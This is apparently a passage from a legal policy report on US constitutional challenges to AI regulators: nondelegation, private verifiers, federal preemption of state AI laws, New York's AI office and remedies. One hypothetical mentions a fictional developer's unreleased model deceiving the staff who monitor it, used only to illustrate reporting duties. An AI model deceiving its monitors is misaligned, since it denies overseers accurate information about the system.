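Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to leave decisions to others if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is lenient, and the Court has struck down statutory provisions for failing it only in 1935, in two cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act. One of the provisions let the President turn codes of "fair competition" drafted by trade groups into binding rules.

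*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed that the test is still lenient. Telecoms carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. The statute sets no rate, and the FCC adjusts the charge every quarter. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three, because Congress had specified whom the fund should help, which kinds of service it should cover and that the FCC should raise an amount "sufficient" for the purpose. Justice Gorsuch wrote the dissent. The Court has also refused to hear a challenge to a law on refrigerant gases. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that the case was an opportunity to change or replace the test.

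A federal AI law would easily survive a nondelegation challenge if it named the dangers it was meant to reduce and required a regulator to write testing rules for them. A developer would have a better chance arguing that a particular rule went beyond the statute, because under *Loper Bright* the judge decides that question without deferring to the agency.

### Private bodies that advise and private bodies that decide

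American courts are stricter when a private body, rather than an agency, exercises federal power. An agency can enlist private help, but the private body must remain subordinate to it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in the second half of *Consumers' Research*. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, produces the financial projections that the FCC uses to set the carriers' charge. The Court upheld this arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review everything it does. The company makes no policy, and its projections have no effect until the FCC has had a chance to revise them.

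Courts disagree about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation. In 2020 Congress authorised it to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's oversight. At first the FTC could reject a rule only if it conflicted with the law or with existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the Authority's policy choices. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that this arrangement made the private Authority superior to the FTC. Congress then let the FTC change any of the Authority's rules, and three appeals courts have since accepted the Authority's rulemaking.

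The courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority, working through another private organisation, can investigate, issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines. It can also sue for injunctions. None of this requires the FTC's permission. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that these powers were unconstitutional. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines later. He described a vet who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and the vet was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

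The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It relied on the FTC's power to review every penalty afresh and to write rules restraining the Authority's investigations. Duncan answered that review comes too late for someone whose property the Authority has already searched, and that the FTC cannot use a rule to rewrite the statute's division of work. His argument is strongest on injunctions, because the statute gives the FTC no part in those lawsuits. The Sixth Circuit's argument is stronger on fines, because the FTC or a judge can suspend them during an appeal.

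The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so the law remains in force across most of the circuit, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). In May, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to hear their case (U.S. Supreme Court, docket in *Oklahoma v. United States*, 2026). As of early December, the Court does not appear to have settled the disagreement.

Another petition, which the case-tracking site Supreme Court Report lists as pending, makes the opposite argument. Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas company, says the Authority is really part of the government, so its directors needed a proper appointment under Article II. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because the Authority was incorporated under Delaware law and the government does not choose its directors. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026)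 sides with Gulf Coast. A private AI regulator could face both challenges, and would have to be subordinate to an agency or follow the rules on federal officers, depending on whether it is considered private or governmental.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that polices stockbrokers under SEC supervision, has fared better. Duncan distinguished it from the horseracing body because the SEC can enforce the same rules itself, remove FINRA's directors and take away its role. He expressed no view on whether FINRA is constitutional.

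FINRA has lost on one point. According to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in November 2024 that FINRA could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the expulsion or the time for seeking review had run out. The court did not decide the larger questions about FINRA's power, and the Supreme Court declined Alpine's appeal in June 2025. In April 2026 a district judge dismissed most of the remaining claims by Alpine and a related firm, holding that their demand for a jury trial belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

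The most useful test of a private body's power is whether its decision can hurt a company before a public official can change it. The fund administrator's projections cannot do this, but expulsion from FINRA could have closed Alpine before the SEC reviewed the case. Courts disagree about whether later review is enough when the harm is smaller or easier to reverse, as with a fine.

### Illinois's independent audits

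The federal cases on private bodies do not govern the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Those cases rest on the articles of the US Constitution that give federal legislative power to Congress and federal executive power to the President, and those articles do not control how a state divides its own powers. The Illinois constitution governs that division, and the Illinois Supreme Court is the final authority on what that constitution means.

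Illinois courts require a legislature that delegates power to identify whom the law regulates, what harm it aims to prevent and what means the administrator may use. The Illinois Supreme Court set out that test in *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), which concerned a public official. Courts in other states have been stricter about delegating power to private bodies. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a foundation that charged cotton growers for eradicating the boll weevil. The court considered, among other things, whether public officials could meaningfully review the foundation's actions and whether its decision-makers had a financial interest in them.

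The Illinois audits should survive this kind of scrutiny. The auditor cannot fine a developer, and only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. An unfavourable audit gives the state evidence, which a court must then assess. American securities law has long required listed companies to publish accounts checked by independent accountants, and those accountants are not generally thought to exercise the SEC's power.

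The risk would grow if the auditor's opinion decided the case. Suppose an auditor finds that Meridale, the fictional developer, does not adequately protect its models from theft, and the attorney general sues on that basis. If the court treated the audit as conclusive, a private firm would have both chosen the standard and found the violation. Illinois can prevent this by writing clear standards itself and letting the developer contest every finding in court.

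The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process does bind the states, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down local laws that let neighbours control how an owner used land. An AI developer could make a similar complaint about an auditor with a financial stake in a rival. Conflict-of-interest rules are a good defence. The Fifth Circuit rejected the due process claim against the horseracing law because the law bars people with financial interests in the horses from the Authority's board.

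### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would give private firms a larger role. In 2019, Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, suggested that governments license private regulators to compete for AI companies' business. The government would set the safety goals, and the regulators would work out how to meet them. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, takes up part of this idea by having the government's testing centre license private auditors.

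Supporters of private auditing argue that the government cannot hire enough specialists or update its rules fast enough. Private firms can pay engineers more and change their tests as models change, and the developers bear the cost. A developer may also be more willing to show its secrets to a contractor than to a government office. The main objection is that a firm that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Leniency is a serious weakness in the policy, but a developer that benefits from it is unlikely to sue.

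The legal risk in a federal scheme depends on the consequences of the verifier's decision. The assessments in the table are inferences from cases on other private bodies.

| What the verifier does | What the public regulator does | Likely position under federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Tests a model and reports the results | Decides how to respond | Lawful |
| Recommends blocking a release | Reviews the recommendation before it takes effect | Probably lawful |
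| Refuses a certificate, which blocks the release at once | Can reverse the refusal later | Doubtful, especially if the delay could ruin the developer |
| Investigates, fines and sues | Has no say until afterwards, if at all | Courts disagree |

A certificate can also affect people outside the industry. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers with a private certificate a defence against some injury claims. Someone hurt by a certified model could object that a private firm had weakened their right to compensation. Because SB 813 was a state bill, that objection would rest on California's constitution and on due process.

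In the EU, the AI Act already lets private "notified bodies" decide whether certain high-risk systems meet the legal requirements, and a provider may need their certificate before selling a system. The bodies in *Meroni* were also private, so a company might argue that the judgment applies to notified bodies too. That argument would be difficult to make because the AI Act sets the requirements, a public authority designates and monitors each body, and the company can appeal if it is refused a certificate.

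Aviation law offers a workable model for a federal scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration can let private people, including aircraft makers' own employees, inspect and certify aircraft on its behalf. It can withdraw that permission at any time, and anyone affected by a private inspector's decision can ask the agency to reconsider it. An AI law could go further and prevent a verifier's refusal from taking effect until the regulator had considered the developer's objection. That would make the scheme easier to defend in court, but the regulator would again need its own specialists. A dangerous model might also stay on sale during the review unless the regulator could order an emergency stop.

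## State AI regulators: federal preemption and state constitutional limits

Federal law can preempt the statute that a state AI regulator enforces, even if the state set up the regulator lawfully. The regulator would keep its staff and budget, but companies could ignore it. The Trump administration has been working towards preemption since December 2025, although no court appears to have held that federal law preempts any state's frontier model law. A state regulator must also comply with its own state's constitution, which is the easier test for New York's new office.

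### What can displace a state law

Under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. People use "preemption" loosely for several kinds of federal pressure, which differ greatly in legal force:

- **An act of Congress.** Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state law. Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, does this, and in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) a federal judge held that it preempted a California law on AI-generated election deepfakes. A court can also infer preemption if federal regulation leaves no room for state rules, if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.
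- **An agency's regulation.** This can displace state law too, but only within the powers Congress gave the agency, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986).
- **The dormant Commerce Clause.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.
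- **An executive order.** The President can tell federal officials what to do, but cannot cancel a state statute without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

The Commerce Clause argument has become harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. A developer in San Francisco therefore cannot defeat New York's reporting rules just by showing that it had to change its procedures in California.

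### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order calls on Congress to set a national standard and, until then, directs several parts of the federal government to act against state laws. It does not itself purport to invalidate any state law.

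The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It appears to be separate from a task force that the Justice Department formed in November 2026, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). The Commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. The second category could include the frontier model laws of California, New York and Illinois, since all three depend on disclosure.

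The order also directs the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This provision could do more damage to DIGIT, New York's AI office, than any other in the order because it concerns the work DIGIT does. But the FCC regulates communications, and it would have to find a statute that gives it power over AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's attempt to bar all state net neutrality laws because the FCC had just disclaimed its own power to regulate broadband that way.

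Even a valid FCC standard might leave the state offices in place. A developer can usually report to both federal and New York regulators, so overlap alone does not put the two reporting duties in conflict. California's law also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

The FCC's deadline runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, which was due on 11 March 2026. The department had not released it by 29 April, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

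The administration could use federal funding to stop states from enforcing their AI laws without preempting those laws. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for some federal broadband funding, as far as federal law allows. It also tells agencies to consider whether they can make other grants conditional on a state not passing such laws or, if it already has, on a binding agreement not to enforce them while it receives the money. A regulator in a state that signed would keep its legal powers but could not use them to enforce those laws during that period. However, Congress must authorise grant conditions, and the conditions must be clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. In New York, such an agreement might also need the consent of the attorney general, who is elected separately from the governor and brings the larger cases under the RAISE Act.

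The President's order directs his advisers to draft a law that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The need for legislation suggests that the order cannot preempt state laws itself.

### Whether Section 5 can preempt state AI laws

The order directed the FTC to explain when Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC issued a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026 and invited comments until 31 July, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

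People who ask a chatbot a question generally expect an accurate answer. If the developer quietly steers the model towards another goal, the FTC may call that deceptive, even if the developer was trying to comply with a state law. Section 5 of the FTC Act would then forbid what the state requires, and the state law would have to give way. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes this as a theory of conflict preemption. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) uses Colorado's revised AI law as an example.

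The FTC Act has no express preemption clause, but it can still preempt state laws that conflict with it. The FTC would have to prove a conflict for each state law it opposes. It could not plausibly claim that the Act preempts the whole field, because states have enforced their own bans on deceptive practices alongside Section 5 for decades.

A conflict between state law and Section 5 will be difficult to prove because the FTC concedes that a company may avoid deceiving anyone by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, the company can obey both laws by adjusting the model as the state requires and telling users that it has done so. The FTC attaches conditions to such disclosures, and would need to show that no workable disclosure could meet them. It could instead argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5. But Congress passed Section 5 to protect the public from dishonest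 and unfair businesses, and reading it as also protecting AI outputs from state legislatures is a stretch.

A court would not owe the FTC's statement much respect either. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a similar assertion by the Food and Drug Administration, made in the introduction to a regulation, that its rules on drug labels preempted state lawsuits. The FTC's statement is guidance, which has even less legal force than a regulation. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would also decide what Section 5 means.

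Campaign groups have also objected. The privacy group EPIC (2026) told the FTC that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that failing to comply is more likely to be. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not preempted, and that policing the accuracy of AI outputs would itself violate the First Amendment. EPIC's argument is more useful to a state regulator because, if correct, it means that Section 5 and the state law do not conflict.

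The statement may still influence companies that never go to court. A developer facing both a state penalty and a federal investigation might well follow the FTC, since the FTC can act nationwide. But even if courts accepted the whole theory, it would hardly affect the frontier model laws. Reporting an incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, for example, does not require a developer to change what its model tells users.

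### Colorado's law and the agreed pause

The federal campaign first reached court in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block its enforcement. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, xAI raised six constitutional claims and argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. It also argued that the Act is vague, burdens interstate commerce and violates equal protection.

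The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its complaint relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by states, rather than on preemption. The department argued that the Act forced companies to discriminate by holding them responsible for unintended differences between groups, and permitted discrimination by exempting systems meant to increase diversity. Both objections concerned the Act's content, and neither would have prevented Colorado from regulating AI in some other way.

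Even the task force's role in the case is unclear. LexBlog says the department acted through the task force, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement never mentioned it.

No judge ruled on any of these claims. Weiser and xAI agreed to a pause, which a magistrate judge approved on 27 April in a *Minute Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). The order gives xAI until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to request an injunction. It bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

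On 14 May Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and re-enacted the state's AI Act in a narrower form. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties to document systems, notify consumers and explain unfavourable decisions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

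How much of this the administration achieved is debatable. Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original Act in 2024, and Weiser also had doubts about it. LexBlog attributes most of the substance of the changes to business pressure and the governor's working group, and credits the federal intervention with hurrying the final stage, which seems a fair reading. Either way, the provisions the administration disliked most are gone, and it did not have to win an argument about preemption.

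The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state published revised draft rules on 6 October and had not issued final rules when it held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) objected to Weiser's promise to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a binding delay because such a promise does not bind future enforcement.

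The April order may already provide a delay. Suppose Colorado adopted its final rules on 15 December 2026. xAI would have until 12 January to seek an injunction. If the court refused one on 12 April, Weiser could pursue only violations that happened after 26 April. The order, as written, would permanently bar him from pursuing earlier ones. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as covering enforcement against xAI, but the order's text contains no such limit, so other companies may try to rely on it.

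The rewrite also weakened xAI's lawsuit. The National Law Review considers many of xAI's claims moot because the rewrite removed the duties to prevent discrimination. The company could amend its complaint to challenge the new disclosure duties instead.

### xAI's cases in California and Minnesota

xAI has done worse in court when states have defended their laws. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

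xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The judge's decision was "flawed from top to bottom", it argued in May, as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The appeal was still pending on 22 July, when outside groups filed briefs supporting the state, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a decision later in 2026.

xAI's third target was Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the creation of fake nude images of real people. The Justice Department also backed xAI in this case, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). In September a judge refused for a second time to suspend the law. The judge found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply", according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).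 The judge also counted xAI's delay against it, because the company sued nearly three months after the law passed and only days before the law took effect.

The table sorts the main claims against Colorado and California by their target.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 overrides the state law | The FTC, in its proposed statement | The state's authority to enforce |
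| The state is regulating conduct outside its borders | xAI, against Colorado | Mainly the state's authority |
| The law burdens interstate commerce | xAI, against Colorado | Mainly the rule's content |
| The law compels speech | xAI, against Colorado and California | The rule's content |
| The law is too vague | xAI, against Colorado | The rule's content |
| The law requires or permits discrimination | xAI and the Justice Department, against Colorado | The rule's content |
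| The law takes trade secrets | xAI, against California | The rule's content |

Most of these claims would leave the regulator in place. If a court struck down a disclosure duty as compelled speech, the legislature could pass a milder one for the same attorney general to enforce. The compelled speech claim still matters to the frontier model offices, because they depend almost entirely on disclosure duties. A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI would bind federal courts in California, where SB 53 applies, but not those in New York or Illinois. The ruling would also concern public statements, and courts may be more tolerant of confidential reports to a regulator.

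As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315. This is partly because the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027. California's law has applied for almost a year, but large developers may find it less burdensome to comply than to sue, particularly if they already publish safety frameworks and do not want to be seen fighting a duty to report dangerous incidents.

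### The Great American AI Act

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the President and the FTC probably cannot do. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, Section 121 would impose a three-year bar on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

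The draft would replace state duties with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have to write and carry out risk management plans before they release new models, and report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal testing centre. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the centre would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The sponsors argue that people in every state use the same models and need the same protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Their opponents include industry groups, unions and civil society organisations. Trahan had already faced significant criticism over the preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

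The word "specifically" in the preemption clause should protect general laws that happen to cover AI. In October 2026, for example, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI under ordinary bans on unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. The clause would probably not block these lawsuits, since they do not depend on any AI statute. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, treats the lawsuits as a sign that attorneys general will now act quickly against AI developers.

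"Development" is harder to interpret. Suppose Meridale, the fictional developer, finds that an unreleased model has deceived the staff who monitor it. A New York duty to report that incident looks like regulation of development. If the same model deceived a customer after its release, New York could argue that it was regulating a product in use. The same law requires both reports, so a court would have to decide whether to preempt only part of it or all of it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) predicts that the draft would preempt a new California law on AI companies. Colorado's rules would be more likely to survive, at least for employers and lenders that use a system somebody else developed.

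If the clause displaced the RAISE Act, DIGIT would still exist but could no longer require reports. It would also struggle to justify charging developers for supervision it could not carry out. New York would have to either fund an idle office for three years or close it and lose the specialists. Preemption normally makes a state law unenforceable without repealing it, so the RAISE Act could apply again after three years unless Congress extended the preemption.

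This remains a draft. In September, senators were negotiating a different draft that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

### How New York's constitution limits its AI office

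A company cannot use the federal Constitution to challenge a state regulator as too independent of the governor, because Article II, the basis for *Slaughter*, covers only the federal executive. In *Dreyer v. Illinois* (1902), the Supreme Court treated the separation of powers within a state as a matter for that state. Many states elect several executive officials, so their governors never had the kind of control that *Slaughter* gives the President. New York's attorney general, for example, is elected, and the governor cannot dismiss her for suing a developer under the RAISE Act.

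New York's constitution separates powers, and the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered the limits of that separation in *Cuomo v. Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government*. The legislature created the commission in 2022 to enforce the state's ethics and lobbying laws. The governor chooses only three of its 11 members, legislative leaders choose six, and the attorney general and the comptroller choose one each. A panel of law school deans screens all the candidates, and the governor cannot dismiss any member.

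Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, sued when the state's ethics commission pursued him over a $5 million book deal. He argued that enforcing ethics laws is executive work, so the legislature could not give it to a body outside the governor's control. Two lower courts agreed with him, according to Holtzman Vogel's *New York’s Highest Court Upholds the Constitutionality of Ethics Commission*.

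On 18 February 2025 the Court of Appeals reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. The majority admitted that the law "goes very near the line" but found that it did not cross it (quoted in Courthouse News, *New York ethics watchdog deemed constitutional via split ruling in Cuomo case*, 2025). The commission's purpose was important to the ruling because it investigates governors, among others, and the majority did not want those it regulates to have "unfettered powers of appointment and removal" over it (quoted in Reinvent Albany, *Statement on COELIG Decision*, 2025).

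DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services, whose superintendent the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent and can dismiss at will. A company therefore could not claim that the legislature had removed the office from the governor's control.

The ruling would matter more if the legislature tried to make DIGIT independent by moving its work to a commission modelled on the ethics body, with most members chosen by legislative leaders. The new commission would supervise private developers, not the governor, so it would lack the conflict of interest that justified the unusual structure in *Cuomo*. That case was close to the limit and was decided by a majority of one, so the court might well rule the other way on the new commission. A commission that checked how state agencies use AI would have a better claim, since the governor would be among those it supervised.

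Other states set different limits. In 2005, for example, California's Supreme Court upheld a coastal planning commission whose voting members are mostly chosen by the legislature, after lawmakers had given those members fixed terms.

DIGIT faces more legal risk from the rules it makes than from its place in government. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals struck down a state health council's restrictions on smoking in public places. The council had a very broad power to protect public health, but the court thought it had used that power to legislate. The council had weighed health against business interests when it wrote exemptions, had almost no guidance from the statute, and had stepped in after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on a bill. Writing the rules had also required little technical expertise.

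A DIGIT rule that required developers to report a new type of incident should pass this test easily, because the RAISE Act expressly mentions additional reporting requirements and deciding which model failures are worth reporting takes specialist knowledge. A rule that required developers to get DIGIT's permission before releasing a model would be harder to defend. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the 2026 amendment removed that ban. If DIGIT restored the ban by regulation, a developer could show the court that the legislature had considered the policy and dropped it.

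## Timing and remedies: what a successful challenge undoes

A company can prove that a regulator's structure is unlawful and still have to pay the fine. In US federal cases, the remedy depends on how the structure breaches Article II of the Constitution. A company will usually get a new hearing if it proves that the official who heard its case never validly took office, but it will usually get no remedy if it proves that Congress gave the official too much protection from dismissal.

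Objections to how an official took office and to the official's protection from dismissal are equally valid, but they affect the official's power differently. An official who never validly took office had no authority to decide the case, while one whom the President could not easily dismiss did have that authority and may have decided the case just as a less protected official would have.

### Five outcomes, from mildest to most severe

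| Outcome | Example | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| A court strikes out one clause | The consumer bureau director's protection from dismissal, 2020 | The bureau and all its powers |
| The regulator redoes one decision | Raymond Lucia's SEC hearing, 2018 | The charges against him |
| A court halts a proceeding | A labour board's cases against three employers, 2024 | The board's other cases |
| Past decisions fall | The labour board's rulings without a quorum, 2010 | Rulings that nobody was still contesting |
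| The body loses its power | The Federal Election Commission, 1976 | Its past acts |

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces federal law on unions and workplace organising, operated for 27 months with only two of its five seats filled and decided almost 600 cases. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the board had needed at least three members. The board then had to revisit the cases still in dispute, but not those in which employers had already settled or complied.

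*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) had a more severe result. Congressional leaders had chosen four of the Federal Election Commission's six voting members, so the Supreme Court held that the commission could not enforce the law. The Court left the commission's past acts valid and delayed the effect of its ruling to give Congress time to change how members were appointed. Congress missed the deadline by about two months, during which the commission had no enforcement powers.

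Courts usually prefer the mildest remedy. Under the doctrine of severability, they ask whether the rest of a law can work without the invalid clause and whether the legislature would have wanted to keep it. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal but kept the agency's powers intact. A court that shared Justice Gorsuch's doubt about whether Congress would have granted those powers without the protection could strike down the powers instead.

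### Suing before the agency has finished

A company that objected to a regulator's structure generally had to go through the agency's own hearing, lose, and then raise the objection in a federal appeals court. In 2020 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sued in a federal trial court when the FTC was about to hold an in-house hearing to challenge its purchase of a rival. Axon argued, among other things, that the judge who would hear the FTC's case had too much protection from being fired. Michelle Cochran, an accountant facing an SEC hearing, made a similar claim.

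The Supreme Court ruled for both of them in April 2023, by nine votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, it held that the agencies' usual appeals process does not stop a trial court from hearing a claim that their structure or existence is unconstitutional. Walker, Balikian and Batista (2023), in *In Axon Justices Continue Reining In Administrative State*, list the three factors that the Court considered:

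- whether the company would otherwise lose any meaningful review by a court;
- whether its claim was separate from the matters that the usual appeals process covers;
- whether the claim fell outside the agency's expertise.

All three factors favoured Axon and Cochran. An appeals court can cancel a penalty, but it cannot undo the hearing that led to it. The Court therefore described having to go through an unlawful proceeding as a "here-and-now injury".

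*Axon* decided only where a company may sue. To stop the agency's hearing while its suit is pending, the company needs a preliminary injunction. It must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour an injunction.

Companies can meet that test most easily in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi because of the Fifth Circuit's *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025). The NLRB had issued complaints against SpaceX, the pipeline company Energy Transfer and the social services directory Findhelp. Each company sued in Texas before its hearing and won an injunction because the NLRB's administrative law judges, and in SpaceX's case also its board members, had too much protection from dismissal. On appeal, the board no longer defended those protections and argued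 instead that a hearing would do the employers no irreparable harm.

The Fifth Circuit upheld the injunctions in August 2025. It held that the employers did not have to show that the removal protections would affect the outcome of their cases. Judge Willett wrote, "The harm is not downstream from the process—it is the process." According to Littler's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Injunction Because NLRB Structure Likely Unconstitutional*, severability could still matter at the final stage. An employer can therefore stop a hearing because of a clause that the court may later strike while leaving the rest of the statute in place.

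Judge Wiener dissented on the board members. He pointed out that *Axon* was about jurisdiction, and that a properly appointed official is not illegitimate merely because a removal clause is invalid. The Second, Sixth and Tenth Circuits require a company to show that the clause affected its case. The Tenth Circuit, for example, refused to halt a product safety case against Leachco, which makes baby products. Wiener's reading fits the Supreme Court's earlier rulings better, though it limits *Axon*'s practical value, since a company could sue early but could rarely stop the hearing.

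Two more appeals courts have refused to halt NLRB hearings. The Third Circuit (2025) held that the Norris-LaGuardia Act, a 1932 law restricting injunctions in labour disputes, left the trial court no power to issue one. The Ninth Circuit agreed later that month and refused Amazon an injunction, according to Proskauer's *Two to One*. An AI regulator could not rely on the Act in a dispute over an AI incident report, so the disagreement over what counts as harm matters more for AI developers.

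Bloomberg Government's *Labor Law Gap Remains in Fifth Circuit Until High Court Rules* (2025) reports that employers filed about twice as many constitutional suits against the board in the 30 days after the Fifth Circuit's ruling as in the previous eight months. A company may not need a local dispute to sue in Texas, since one of SpaceX's suits there arose from a case in California.

Axon never had to win its constitutional argument, because the FTC dropped the case in October 2023. The NLRB dismissed some of the charges against SpaceX for a reason unrelated to the company's constitutional argument, after the National Mediation Board ruled that the labour law for railways and airlines covers the company. The Fifth Circuit then dismissed a SpaceX appeal in June 2026, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026).

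### Relief after the agency has acted

*Collins v. Yellen* (2021) is an obstacle for a company that sues after the agency's decision. In 2008 the Federal Housing Finance Agency took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large mortgage companies. It later agreed that they would pay the Treasury nearly all their net worth every quarter. Shareholders other than the Treasury sued, and the Supreme Court agreed with them that the director's protection from dismissal was unconstitutional.

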